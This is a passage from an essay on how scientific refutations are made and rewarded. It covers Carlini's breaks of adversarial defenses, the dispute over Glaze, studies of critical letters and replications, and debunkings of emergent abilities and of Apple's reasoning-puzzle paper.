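Carlini and colleagues benefited from the dispute, since they presented their attack at IEEE S&P, but the inventors kept their prize. If judges can reward a method while knowing about an attack on it, the threat of refutation will do little to make authors more careful.

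Carlini was careful about whom he blamed. He praised the first author, Yangsibo Huang, then early in her doctorate, for clear writing and correct code, and said she had done everything a first author should. He seems to have kept in mind that a junior researcher has more to lose than a senior one from a public attack by a well-known critic.

### Whether publishing the attack on Glaze hurt artists

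Some image generators can learn to imitate an artist from a few examples, and many artists fear losing customers to the imitations. Ben Zhao's laboratory at the University of Chicago released Glaze in March 2023 to prevent this kind of imitation. An artist runs it on a picture before posting the picture online. Glaze makes changes that people barely notice but that should cause a model trained on the picture to learn a different style.

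*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (2024), by Hönig, Rando and colleagues including Carlini and Tramèr, tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. The researchers trained one model on an artist's protected pictures and another on the same artist's unprotected ones, then asked paid online workers which model's imitations were better. Workers would choose the first model about half the time if the protection made no difference, and almost never if it worked. When the researchers used their best method of getting around the protection, workers chose the first model more than 40 percent of the time for the median artist, whichever tool was used.

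Glaze did worse than expected even when nobody tried to bypass it. The workers preferred the imitation from protected pictures 30 percent of the time, while the Glaze team's tests implied at most 10 percent. Hönig and colleagues think small differences in the training software explain the gap, and an artist cannot control which software an imitator uses.

This evidence is harder to check than a break of an image classifier because no formula can determine whether a picture has an artist's style. The critics had to rely on opinion. They wanted artists to judge the pictures, but most of those they approached were reluctant to join a study that would show the limits of the tools. A few artists agreed that the imitations of their own work succeeded. Hönig and colleagues argue that ordinary people's opinions matter anyway, because they buy art.

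The critics also had to test Glaze without seeing its code. The Glaze team says on its website that it keeps the code private "to raise the bar for adaptive attacks". Secrecy probably slows down some imitators, but it also hinders people who would tell artists that the tool is weak.

Another group had published an earlier attack, IMPRESS, in 2023. The Glaze team replied in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) that it had little effect on artists who were not already famous. Hönig and colleagues therefore tested their attack on five historical artists and five contemporary ones whose styles the model had probably not learned well. Their best method scored 42.2 percent on the first group and 43.5 percent on the second, so the objection does not apply to the new attack.

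Hönig and colleagues posted their paper on 17 June 2024. Within a week, someone forwarded Carlini several messages that Zhao had written about him on a public Discord server with 15,000 members. Carlini says Zhao accused him of not caring about people and had said much the same the year before. He suggests Zhao was unhappy because Carlini had already broken several of his group's defenses. We have only Carlini's side of this exchange. He replied publicly and named Zhao, which he considered fair because Zhao is a tenured full professor.

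Carlini replied that when to publish depends on whether anyone can fix the flaw. As a student at Berkeley, he found a way to change other students' enrolment. He kept quiet for four years because the university would take a long time to repair the system and students had no choice about using it. He once gave OpenAI 90 days to fix a flaw in ChatGPT. Glaze is different because an artist cannot take back a picture that other people have already downloaded. A better version of Glaze protects new pictures but not the old copies, which an imitator can keep until an attack appears.

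Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a thousand artists a day post pictures believing that Glaze protects them. A 90-day delay would leave the pictures of another 90,000 artists permanently exposed. Carlini concludes that it is "strictly better" to publish as early as possible. This is slightly overstated, because a delay would also keep the method from some imitators for 90 days, which artists whose work was already online might value. But Hönig and colleagues used only techniques older than the tools, so they believe that even unskilled imitators could have bypassed the protection from the start. If so, secrecy gave those artists little protection.

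The critics warned the tools' developers before publishing. In its formal statement, the Glaze team thanked them for their rigorous testing and for "responsibly disclosing it to us before making it public", a very different tone from that of the Discord messages as Carlini describes them. The team confirmed that the attack had a significant effect on the first version of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0, but said that it often damaged the pictures, especially faces and textured art. In the same statement, the team announced version 2.1, which had extra resistance. It later tried the critics' own code and acknowledged that this produced better pictures than its imitation of the attack.

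Under the heading "Key Difference of Opinion", the team disputed the idea that imperfect protection is worse than none. Spam filters and antivirus programs are useful even though people keep finding ways past them. The team wrote that artists suffer harm every day and that most understand they will need to update their tools and treat their pictures again. But Hönig and colleagues fear that artists who trust a weak tool will post work they would otherwise have kept offline.

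Who is right depends on what artists would do without Glaze. Many have to show their work online to find customers. If they would post it anyway, Glaze lowers the picture quality somewhat and may stop a few lazy imitators. If they would have held it back, false confidence in Glaze could do real damage. The comparison with spam filters is imperfect, because a spam filter that fails can be updated to catch later messages, and the ones it missed usually do no lasting harm.

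The Glaze website warns that the tool is not permanent and that a "future algorithm" might overcome it. An artist reading that warning in 2023 would not have learned that existing techniques could already do so.

The dispute does not appear to have hurt either side's career. Hönig and colleagues published their paper at ICLR in 2025. By March of that year, people had downloaded Glaze more than 5 million times, according to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025). Zhao had recorded a TED talk, his laboratory had won an award from an artists' association, and *MIT Technology Review* had named Shawn Shan, who coded Glaze's algorithm, its Innovator of the Year. In June 2025 a different group of researchers announced that they had found serious weaknesses in both Glaze and Nightshade, the laboratory's second tool. The University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators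 at risk, researchers say* (2025) put the two tools' combined downloads at almost nine million. The Glaze team has since released version 2.2. Download counts don't show how many artists knew about the attacks, or how many knew and still thought some protection was worth having.

### An impossible claim at IEEE S&P

In *Sabre*, Diallo and Patras (2024) proposed a defense that filters an image before it reaches the classifier. One of their tests used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in which each pixel runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Researchers usually let the attacker change each pixel by up to 0.3. Diallo and Patras also tried larger limits and, as Carlini reports, claimed over 60 percent accuracy at a limit of 0.5. The argument over Sabre began with this figure, which no classifier could have achieved.

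To see why this is impossible, consider a plain grey picture in which every pixel is 0.5. For any pixel value v between 0 and 1,

|v − 0.5| ≤ 0.5

so the attacker may turn every picture in the collection into the same grey square. The classifier then has to label all of them without any information about which digit each one used to be. If it answers "7", it is right about the sevens and wrong about everything else. Choosing answers at random does no better on average. With ten equally common digits,

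robust accuracy ≤ 1/10

whatever the defense does. A stronger attack could push the accuracy lower still, but nothing can lift it above 10 percent. A reported figure of over 60 percent can only mean that the attack in the test was not working properly.

A reviewer could have made this argument without running any code, and Carlini and various co-authors had already published it twice. He found a second warning sign in the same paper, which reported that Sabre was 83 percent accurate on ordinary pictures and 94 percent on pictures under attack. Diallo and Patras answered that their filter removes noise, which improves accuracy. Carlini replied that, in that case, an attacker would do more damage by leaving the picture alone than by using the attack they had tested.

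The defense that IEEE S&P accepted in 2023 had an even stranger reported result. An attacker allowed to change each pixel by up to 2.5 succeeded only about 30 percent of the time. Since a change of 1 is already enough to turn any pixel value into any other, this attacker should never fail.

The grey square shows the test was faulty, but not how well Sabre works at the usual limit of 0.3. To measure that, Carlini made the one-line correction mentioned earlier, which cut Sabre's accuracy to 0 percent. He gives the details in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024).

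Diallo and Patras responded that they had released incomplete code, and sent a new version, which contained a component their paper had not described. They said they had left it out of the paper for lack of space and that it was not fundamental to the method. Carlini objected that if Sabre did not need the component, his first attack had broken Sabre, and if Sabre did need it, the paper should have described it. He then broke the new version, again by changing one line.

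The authors now said that this version was also incomplete and needed a further adjustment to work on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images. Carlini emailed them six times in six weeks to ask what the adjustment was, but received neither code nor a description. He appealed to the conference's program chairs, who exchanged several messages with him but could not get the information either. He made the dispute public on 6 May 2024, two weeks before the conference.

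Diallo still presented Sabre at the conference. In late May the authors finally sent Carlini their code, which included about 300 lines of changes that the paper did not mention. He broke the defense by disabling one line. He wrote that he was "tired of this whole saga" and that there was nothing new to learn from a third break.

Carlini had written in the same post that security researchers are lucky because when they disagree with a paper, they can break its defense, while researchers in other fields can only "complain bitterly". With Sabre he had to complain anyway, because a break refutes only one version of a defense, and authors who keep changing it can always say that the critic attacked the wrong one. The attacks took very little work. Most of the effort, K in the formula pV − K − qL, went into trying to find out what he was supposed to be attacking.

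Several people he respects tried to talk him out of publishing, and he expected that he was "not going to be making any friends". He also felt bad about criticising reviewers and program chairs, who are volunteers. He sounded less worried in his reply to Zhao a few weeks later, writing that anyone worth having as a friend would not mind, though that is probably easier to believe for someone with a secure job and many prizes.

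Carlini had broken more than 30 published defenses by then, and thought that hundreds or even thousands of other people could do the same. He found it "wild" that dozens of them were not racing to break papers from the most prestigious conferences. But they have good reason not to, because under the priority rule an uninteresting attack earns little credit, even if the paper it refutes is badly wrong. Carlini himself called his first attack on Sabre "entirely uninteresting". Someone who breaks a defense this way can expect weeks of argument and some annoyed colleagues, and the resulting paper may never get into a conference.

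To make breaking defenses a little more rewarding, he offered to buy dinner for anyone who sends him a working attack on a defense against adversarial examples before he posts his own. The defense must have appeared at one of four leading security conferences (IEEE S&P, USENIX Security, CCS or NDSS). Defenses at machine learning conferences do not qualify because there are too many of them.

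## Which journal papers are criticised and what the critics gain

Carlini is an unusual critic, and his disputes all come from one area of computer science. Journals that print formal criticism of their own articles offer broader evidence on which papers attract critics and how much credit the critics get. For *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024) collected over 3,000 *critical letters*, short articles that each criticise one recent paper in the same journal. Journals publish these letters under names such as "comment" or "matters arising". Editors or reviewers normally vet them, and the criticised authors often reply.

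The letters came from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences), *Physical Review Letters* and five more specialised physics journals, *Physical Review A* to *E*. In *Science* and the physics journals, a letter's title includes the title of the paper it criticises, so Chen and colleagues could search for the pairs. For *Nature* and *PNAS*, they followed links on the journals' websites. They left out papers that the journal or authors eventually retracted.

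A member of the team read 214 recent letters and judged that 90 percent of those in *Nature* and 95 percent of those in *Science* cast doubt on some claim in the target paper. For *PNAS* the study gives several figures, between 65 and 75 percent. About two-thirds of the *Nature* and *Science* letters contained new evidence, such as a fresh analysis of the data. One letter that was not counted as casting doubt on a claim complained that the developers of an AI system for breast cancer screening had not released the data and code needed to reproduce their study, but did not dispute the findings.

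### Critics choose well-known papers

Chen and colleagues ranked each criticised paper against others from the same journal, field and period by the citations it received in its first three years. If critics chose their targets at random, the average rank would be close to the 50th percentile.

| Journal | Criticised papers | Share of the journal's papers | Average citation percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
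| *Nature* | 179 | 0.7% | 67.0 |
| *Science* | 396 | 1.6% | 66.2 |
| *PNAS* | 513 | 0.7% | 67.7 |
| *Physical Review Letters* | 834 | 1.5% | 54.2 |
| *Physical Review A* to *E* | 746 | 0.3% | 58.7 |

An average of 67 is about what we would expect if a paper's chance of drawing a letter were proportional to its rank. A paper at the 90th percentile would then be three times as likely to draw one as a paper at the 30th. For *Physical Review Letters*, a similar straight-line calculation makes the higher-ranked paper only about a third more likely to draw a letter. So critics favour famous papers, strongly in the general journals and slightly in physics, but they also write about less famous ones. Citations alone are a poor guide to which papers will draw a letter, especially in physics.

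Criticised papers were also more likely to have been mentioned in a news story or a tweet, and they were over-represented among the most tweeted papers. They tended to be more novel and to draw on more fields than other papers, but these differences were smaller. Much of the difference in novelty disappeared when Chen and colleagues compared papers with similar numbers of citations.

Chen and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that when more people read a paper, someone is more likely to spot a mistake. Editors may also prefer to print letters about popular papers. The study cannot rule this out because it has no data on rejected letters, though the pattern appears at journals with different policies. Under either explanation, obscure papers are criticised less often. They may contain just as many errors, but fewer people look for those errors and fewer readers hear about the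 ones that are found.

Critics do not seem to avoid powerful people. Chen and colleagues had expected researchers at elite universities to receive fewer letters, but found no notable difference. In *PNAS* and *Physical Review Letters*, papers whose first author had been publishing for at least ten years were somewhat more likely to receive a letter. In the formula pV − K − qL, a powerful target might increase L, the loss from retaliation, but probably also increases V, the credit for success, so the two could cancel out. Fear of retaliation may also discourage people from writing letters at all, whoever the target is, and these data would not show that.

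### Whether criticism helps its target

Radicchi (2012), in *In science "there is no bad publicity"*, examined thirteen outlets covering physics, medicine, geology, environmental science and science in general, and found the same link between criticism and citations. Papers that drew a formal comment had, on average, far more citations than papers that did not. Only 3 percent of the papers in *Physical Review Letters* had drawn a comment, but at least five of the journal's sixteen most cited papers had.

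Criticised papers may have more citations because critics choose papers that were going to be popular anyway, so the difference doesn't show that criticism brings a paper more readers. Suppose a journal publishes 100 papers that will get 200 citations each and 900 that will get 20 each, whether or not anyone comments on them. If critics comment on 10 of the popular papers and 9 of the others, the commented papers will average about 115 citations and the rest about 37, even though the comments had no effect on citations.

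Comments in *Physical Review Letters* came out about thirteen months after their targets on average, and those in *Science* about eight months after, so the period before the comment was too short for Radicchi to measure a trend. He suspected that both explanations were partly true: scientists can tell early which papers will matter, and a dispute then draws more attention to them.

Chen and colleagues paired each criticised paper with an uncriticised one from the same journal and field that had about as many citations when the critical letter came out. Over the next three years, citations to the two groups grew at about the same rate. The only exception was in specialised physics journals, where citations to the criticised papers grew slightly faster, but the difference was barely statistically significant. The letters therefore seem to have neither helped nor hurt the papers they criticised.

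A similar comparison found no clear effect on the authors' output or citations in the five years after a letter. This evidence is weaker because it was hard to find a close match for each author. The main comparison included only 41 first authors from *Nature* and 82 from *PNAS*, so it could easily have missed moderate harm to some careers. The results also exclude retracted papers, where criticism had the most serious consequences.

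### How little credit the letters bring

The letters may have so little effect partly because few people see them. In the general journals, only about 10 percent of later papers that cite the target also cite the letter. In the physics journals, about 15 percent do, and both figures decline over time. Researchers who cite the letter tend to work on topics close to the target's. People from more distant fields, who are probably least able to spot the problem themselves, are more likely to cite the target alone.

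The pattern is similar in economics. *Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2023) followed all 56 comments that the *American Economic Review*, one of the field's top journals, published between 2010 and 2020. The average comment received 7 citations a year, while the average target received 74. The ratio of a comment's citations to its target's averaged 14 percent across the disputes and never exceeded 40 percent. The original authors cited their own criticised work in 190 later papers but mentioned the comment in only 22 of them.

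Some comments deserve to be ignored, since they raise only a minor point or confirm most of the original paper. Ankel-Peters and his co-authors therefore read every exchange and picked out the comments they thought people should always, or at least sometimes, cite alongside the target. These comments were neglected too. There was weak evidence that the comments reduced citations to some targets. Of 40 papers with enough data, 23 showed a statistically significant break in their citation trend after the comment, but citations declined for only five.

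Citations are also an imperfect measure of whether anyone listened to a critic. *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (Bao and Teplitskiy, 2023) reviews evidence that researchers often cite papers to make their own arguments more persuasive, sometimes without reading them closely. A researcher might also accept a comment and drop an idea without citing anybody. But people who hire and promote scientists count citations, so the critic gains little even if the criticism changed some minds.

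These comments often come from the researchers who most need credit. At the *American Economic Review*, the critics had finished their doctorates nine years earlier on average, compared with fifteen for the authors they criticised, and many were just starting their careers. Orley Ashenfelter, a former editor of the journal, told Ankel-Peters and colleagues that in tenure decisions comments "do not receive the same 'points' as other publications". Another former editor, Robert Moffitt, suspected that many economists would rather criticise a paper, openly or by implication, in a new paper of their own than spend months arguing with its authors.

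Comments made up more than 10 percent of the journal's papers in the 1980s but only 2 or 3 percent in recent years. Radicchi found a decline at every journal he could follow for long enough. He suggested that a comment takes as much work as a normal article, does little for a career and can make enemies, but he also thought that better peer review or a lack of time to read might explain the decline.

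None of these studies followed the critics' careers, so we can't learn from them whether a letter helps someone get a job. A comment in a leading journal still counts as a publication there, which may be worth a lot to a junior researcher even if nobody cites it. WEAI's *2025 Best EI Article Award Announced* names the study of neglected comments the best article of the year in *Economic Inquiry*. This fits the priority rule, since the study won the prize for a new finding while the 56 comments it examined attracted little notice.

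### Which results economists choose to check

Besides writing comments, researchers can check a result by replicating it. *Replication studies in economics* (Mueller-Langer, Fecher and colleagues, 2019) found that only 0.1 percent of publications in the top 50 economics journals from 1974 to 2014 were replications. Economists were more likely to replicate papers that had a high impact or came from leading institutions. In a blog post about the study, Mueller-Langer (2018) writes that reputational rewards at least partly drive replication, and suggests keeping a record of replications, including informal ones, so that researchers can get credit for them.

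The 0.1 percent figure depends heavily on what counts as a replication. *Do Economists Replicate?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer) found that differences in definition are the main reason published estimates disagree so much. *Replications in Development Economics* (Sukhtankar, 2017) included unpublished working papers and found attempts to replicate 71 of 1,138 empirical papers, or about 6 percent. The rate was 12.5 percent for randomised trials and 5.5 percent for other papers. Trials may be more prominent or easier to check, but the gap may also be partly luck, because the 12.5 percent represents just 15 trials.

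Editors who answered Galiani, Gertler and Romero's survey favoured replications that overturn a finding. Esther Duflo, another editor of the *American Economic Review*, told Ankel-Peters and colleagues that the journal publishes a comment if it makes a methodological contribution or if "results in very influential papers are overturned". Critics who want to publish there therefore have reason to target famous papers, because both readers and the editor are more interested in them.

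This preference can also mislead readers about how often research is wrong. Suppose that replicators overturn 35 percent of the results they check, and that journals publish every one of those replications but only 29 percent of the rest, matching the share of surveyed editors who would consider a confirming one. The share of published replications that overturn a result would then be

0.35 / (0.35 + 0.65 × 0.29) ≈ 0.65

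A reader of the journals would conclude that about two-thirds of the results had failed, when only about one-third had.

### Whether unreliable papers get more citations

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, found evidence that famous papers are wrong more often than obscure ones. They used data from three large projects that had tried to replicate experiments from psychology, economics, and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. The projects chose papers by fixed rules, so the results do not depend on what individual critics found interesting. If famous papers are wrong more often, critics who target them to gain recognition are at least more likely to find errors.

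Among 80 papers, those that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations by the end of 2019 than those that succeeded, or about 16 more per year. The gap did not shrink after the failures became public. Only 12 percent of later citations to the failed papers acknowledged the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers lower their standards when a result is interesting, though they say they cannot test this directly. They point out that experts who bet on the outcomes beforehand predicted them well, so reviewers could presumably have had the same doubts.

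Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, reanalysed the data and disagreed. He objected to the original Poisson regression because it assumes that the variance of the citation counts equals their mean. In these data the mean was 438 and the variance 504,639, because a few papers had an enormous number of citations. Ignoring that much variance can make a chance difference look significant. Raff tried six simple alternatives, and the papers that failed to replicate did not have more citations in any of them. He then built a model that followed citations year by year and treated each field separately. He found no relationship between replication and citations in psychology, economics or social science, but in medicine the papers that replicated had more citations.

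Raff's objection to the Poisson model is not decisive, because Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had used robust standard errors, a common remedy for this problem, and had allowed for differences between the three projects. The two sides also analysed different sets of papers: Raff found 139 in the data and could not work out how Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had arrived at 80. Their captions indicate that they used only the psychology papers on which experts had bet, which probably explains the difference. If so, their finding may not hold for the other psychology papers, and it would be risky to assume that famous papers in general are less reliable.

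Raff also analysed a separate set of machine learning papers that he had tried to reproduce himself. Those he could reproduce received citations at a higher rate, and so did those whose authors had released their code. However, he had chosen many of the papers because they interested him, and one person's failed attempt does not prove that a paper is wrong. Reproducible papers may be cited more because researchers find it easier to build on a method they can get to work. If this pattern holds more widely, the least reliable machine learning papers are disproportionately those with few citations, which critics have the least reason to check.

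When Raff first released these data, he withheld the papers' titles. He had failed to reproduce nearly 100 papers and worried that people would take this as proof that nobody could, which might be stressful for junior authors. He had also received many emails about the work, "sometimes heated". In the later release he added a little noise to the citation counts to make the papers harder to identify. His caution is understandable, but it means that other researchers cannot easily find out which papers he failed to reproduce, and those papers' authors lose no reputation.

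There is some evidence that a failed replication reduces a paper's citations more than a critical letter does. In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) compared the citations of 228 papers after a failed replication with what each paper's earlier trend would predict. Citations were about 14 percent lower than predicted, and the gap widened with time. They could not rule out other causes, such as changing standards in psychology. Even if the failed replications caused the whole decline, the papers kept about 86 percent of their expected citations.

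### How far this applies to machine learning

Machine learning conferences have nothing quite like a critical letter. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the largest conferences have no way to attach corrections to a published paper and cannot force its authors to withdraw it. ICLR lets people post public comments on submissions, but few readers see them. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for representing documents as lists of numbers, whose paper has almost 14,000 citations. One of the paper's two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible, but readers can learn this only by piecing together comments scattered across the internet.

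Nakkiran's critique in *Distill*, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, has about 2 percent as many citations as its target, *Adversarial Examples are not Bugs, They are Features*. It looks even more neglected than the economics comments, which averaged 14 percent of their targets' citations. But this is a single example, and Schaeffer and colleagues chose it to show that critiques need a better outlet. The "Too" in the title also suggests that Nakkiran wanted to qualify the original claim rather than reject it, in which case many people could reasonably cite only the original.

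The journal evidence is probably a better guide to which machine learning papers attract critics than to what the critics gain. Journal letters are short and exist only to criticise one paper, while a machine learning critic can write a full paper with a new method that other people will use. This is why some attacks on image-classifier defenses have so many citations. Such attacks can also be more conclusive than a letter about how to interpret an experiment. But a journal can link a letter to its target, while a reader of a conference paper may not know that a critique exists.

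The size of the preference for famous papers is harder to guess. Most readers of a machine learning conference paper work in the field, as with the specialised physics journals, where the preference was weaker. But some machine learning papers get as much press coverage as any paper in *Nature*. *PNAS* accepts letters only within six months of the original paper, before most papers have become famous. Machine learning critics have no such deadline, so they can wait and choose among the papers that become famous.

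## Two widely reported debunkings of claims about language models

Refutations in machine learning occasionally become news outside the field. In 2023 three Stanford researchers argued that the skills language models seemed to acquire suddenly as they grew were mostly a product of how people scored them. In June 2025 a team at Apple reported that "reasoning" models, then the most advanced kind, failed completely on harder versions of some classic puzzles. Both findings contradicted common beliefs in the field and got a lot of attention, which fits the idea that people notice surprising refutations of famous claims. But this is weak evidence, because a surprising refutation that everyone ignored would not have become well known.

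### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

A language model writes text one *token* at a time, usually a word, part of a word or a few digits. Larger models make fewer errors per token, with fairly steady improvement as size increases. But in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) described abilities that did not seem to improve steadily. They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Arithmetic was a prominent example. The idea worried people who work on AI safety, since a larger model might acquire a dangerous skill without warning.

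Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a duller explanation. (Rylan Schaeffer later led the call for a conference track for refutations.) Suppose a model gets each token right with probability s, and the answer to a question has L tokens. If the errors are independent,

chance that the whole answer is right ≈ sᴸ

average number of wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − s)

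Here are some invented figures for six models of increasing size and an answer of ten tokens.

| Model | Each token right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 4 | 80% | 10.7% | 2 |
| 5 | 90% | 34.9% | 1 |
| 6 (largest) | 99% | 90.4% | 0.1 |

The number of wrong tokens falls by about one from each model to the next. The share of perfect answers barely changes across the first three models, then jumps from 35 to 90 percent at the end. Someone who counted only perfect answers would think the largest model had suddenly learned arithmetic. A small test strengthens this illusion, because with 100 questions the smallest model would probably score zero and appear to have no ability at all.

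Schaeffer and his co-authors admit that the errors are not independent, but the resulting curves look much like the published ones. They tested the explanation by asking four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. The largest model seemed to jump ahead when they counted only perfect answers, but the jump disappeared when they regraded the same answers by how many tokens someone would have to change to correct them. They also asked more questions, and found that even the smallest model got perfect answers more often than chance.

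They then turned to BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests. Two all-or-nothing scoring methods accounted for more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities that another researcher had identified there. One gives credit only if the answer matches exactly, the other only if the model rates the right option most likely. The figure would be high anyway if most of the tests used those two methods, although Schaeffer and his co-authors point out that BIG-Bench often scores one test in several ways. Regrading is better evidence because it changes the scores without changing the answers. The jumps in Google's LaMDA models also disappeared when they were regraded with a score that gives partial credit for confidence in the right option. Finally, the researchers produced "emergent" abilities in image networks, where they knew of no reports of any, by choosing a strict enough metric.

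### Whether some of the jumps are real

The paper is a critique of how people interpreted the original measurements, which were correct. But the jump from 35 to 90 percent is real for a person who asks a model to add two numbers, because they need every digit to be right. It is also real for somebody worried that a model could carry out a dangerous ten-step task. The paper gives that person a way to anticipate the jump, by measuring how reliably smaller models do each step, but little reason to stop worrying.

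News coverage was less careful than the paper. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, a news item from the authors' university, suggested that readers could "perhaps put that particular concern about AI to bed". The paper says only that emergent abilities "may not be a fundamental property" of larger models.

Other researchers think some jumps are real whatever the metric. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, accepts that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but reports that others persist. One kind appears when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points. Some runs acquire the ability and others do not, with few in between. The average over many runs can then rise gradually even though no single run did. The survey also describes abrupt reorganisations inside models. Schaeffer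 and his co-authors therefore explain the arithmetic results and most of the BIG-Bench cases well, but researchers still have to check whether the explanation applies to each new ability.

The paper was one of two that won the main Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS in 2023, when the conference accepted 3,540 of 13,300 submissions, according to Globerson, Saenko and colleagues (2023), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*. Schaeffer was a second-year graduate student when the Stanford news item came out. Like the prize-winning 2018 study of image-classifier defenses, the paper gave other people something new to use, a simple model of how metrics distort progress. It was also easy to summarise, as Schaeffer did when he told Stanford HAI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

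The claim he attacked was just as quotable. Austin ML Journal Club's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* mentions a *Vice* headline that called the abilities "scary", and criticizes machine learning papers for using more eye-catching language than papers in many other fields.

### Apple's puzzles

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. By 2025 these models did very well on mathematics tests, but they might have seen some of the questions in training. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) therefore used four puzzles whose difficulty they could increase one step at a time.

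In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Checker Jumping the player swaps two rows of pieces, and in Blocks World the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

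The Apple team analysed 25 attempts by each model at each puzzle size, and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A program checked every move, and one illegal move failed the whole attempt. Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on the easiest puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds scored about zero on hard ones.

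The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, and mostly at three pairs in River Crossing, which takes only 11 moves to solve. As the puzzles approached that level of difficulty, the models also began to write less working, although they were mostly far below the token limit. Giving them the solution method did not help. Shojaee and her co-authors suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

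The arithmetic behind the emergence dispute also applies here, in reverse. Suppose a model has a 99 percent chance of getting each move right, however many disks there are. The Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the model's chance of completing it without a mistake is 0.99 raised to that power. That is 73 percent with five disks, 28 percent with seven, 8 percent with eight and 0.6 percent with nine. A chart of these results would show a collapse at about the number of disks where Apple found one, even though the model's accuracy on each move stays the same.

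The Apple team had some evidence against such a simple account. With ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got through more than 100 moves before its first mistake, but with twelve it failed before move 50, which a constant error rate would not predict. In a revised version of the paper, the team also removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens. The model still collapsed, slightly earlier than before, so random choices were not the main cause, but a model can make regular mistakes without them.

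### A rebuttal written partly as a joke

Within days of Apple's paper, Alex Lawsen of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy posted a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). He listed as his co-author "C. Opus", which was Claude Opus, an AI model made by Anthropic. In a revised version, Lawsen explains that he removed Claude's name because the preprint server does not allow AI authors. He had the idea, ran the experiments and spotted the main mistake in Apple's paper, while Claude did most of the writing.

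That mistake was in Apple's River Crossing puzzle. The boat held three people in all the larger versions, which makes the puzzle impossible to solve with six or more pairs. Apple had given the models a score of zero on these impossible versions. The criticism was correct, and it refuted part of Apple's evidence.

Lawsen's argument about output limits was much weaker. He estimated that a model needs about 10 tokens per move. A puzzle with fifteen disks takes 32,767 moves, or more than 300,000 tokens, which is far over the limit. But a puzzle with eight disks takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, so the limit cannot explain why models failed there. The first version of the rebuttal avoided this problem by assuming that a model had to write out the full list of moves again at every step. On that assumption, models would run out of room at six or seven disks, close to where they had failed.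 Readers pointed out that models do not work that way. The first version also gave a figure of five tokens per move, but its formulas used ten.

Lawsen admits both errors in the revised version and accepts that the models could have fitted the moves for at least twelve disks in their answers. He argues instead that they cut their answers short to save space, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". That may be why some answers were unfinished, but it does not explain the wrong moves that Shojaee and her co-authors report, the first of which typically came at around move 40 or 50 with eight disks.

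He also asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with fifteen disks. He reports "very high accuracy" but gives no figures, and says he could not afford enough trials for good statistics. Apple's team responded to the general idea of asking for a program. They said it tests something else, because standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, and compared it to letting a student use software in an exam on doing integrals by hand.

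Lawsen later described the rebuttal as a joke. The Decoder, a news site about AI, quotes him as calling its spread "kind of scary". In a longer account quoted by Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*, Lawsen says he meant the paper as "obvious satire", but a researcher told him that they regularly had to review conference submissions of about the same quality. "That's when I realised I'd messed up," he wrote. "Joke" does not fully describe the paper, because the revised version carefully corrects the calculations and recommends future research. Its criticism of River Crossing was also right, whether or not he meant it seriously.

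### More careful tests

Apple's revised paper leaves out River Crossing with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi with more than twelve disks. It says that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" in River Crossing at that size, but never plainly says that the omitted puzzles were impossible. It also says that the main findings survive because models mostly failed from three pairs onwards. The claim about accuracy is also slightly weaker. The first version described accuracy as "ultimately collapsing to zero", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Did Apple researchers overstate "The Illusion of Thinking" in reasoning models* (2025), and the revised version says "near-zero".

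Some critics thought that supplying a method for the Tower of Hanoi had made no difference only because models already knew it. In response, the team added a test that supplied a method for Checker Jumping, and this did not help either. But the method was a trial-and-error search, so a model still had to find the solution itself. Shin (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a journal club's write-up with the same title as Apple's paper, noticed another weakness in the Hanoi test. The prompt told models that they "can" use the method but did not require them to.

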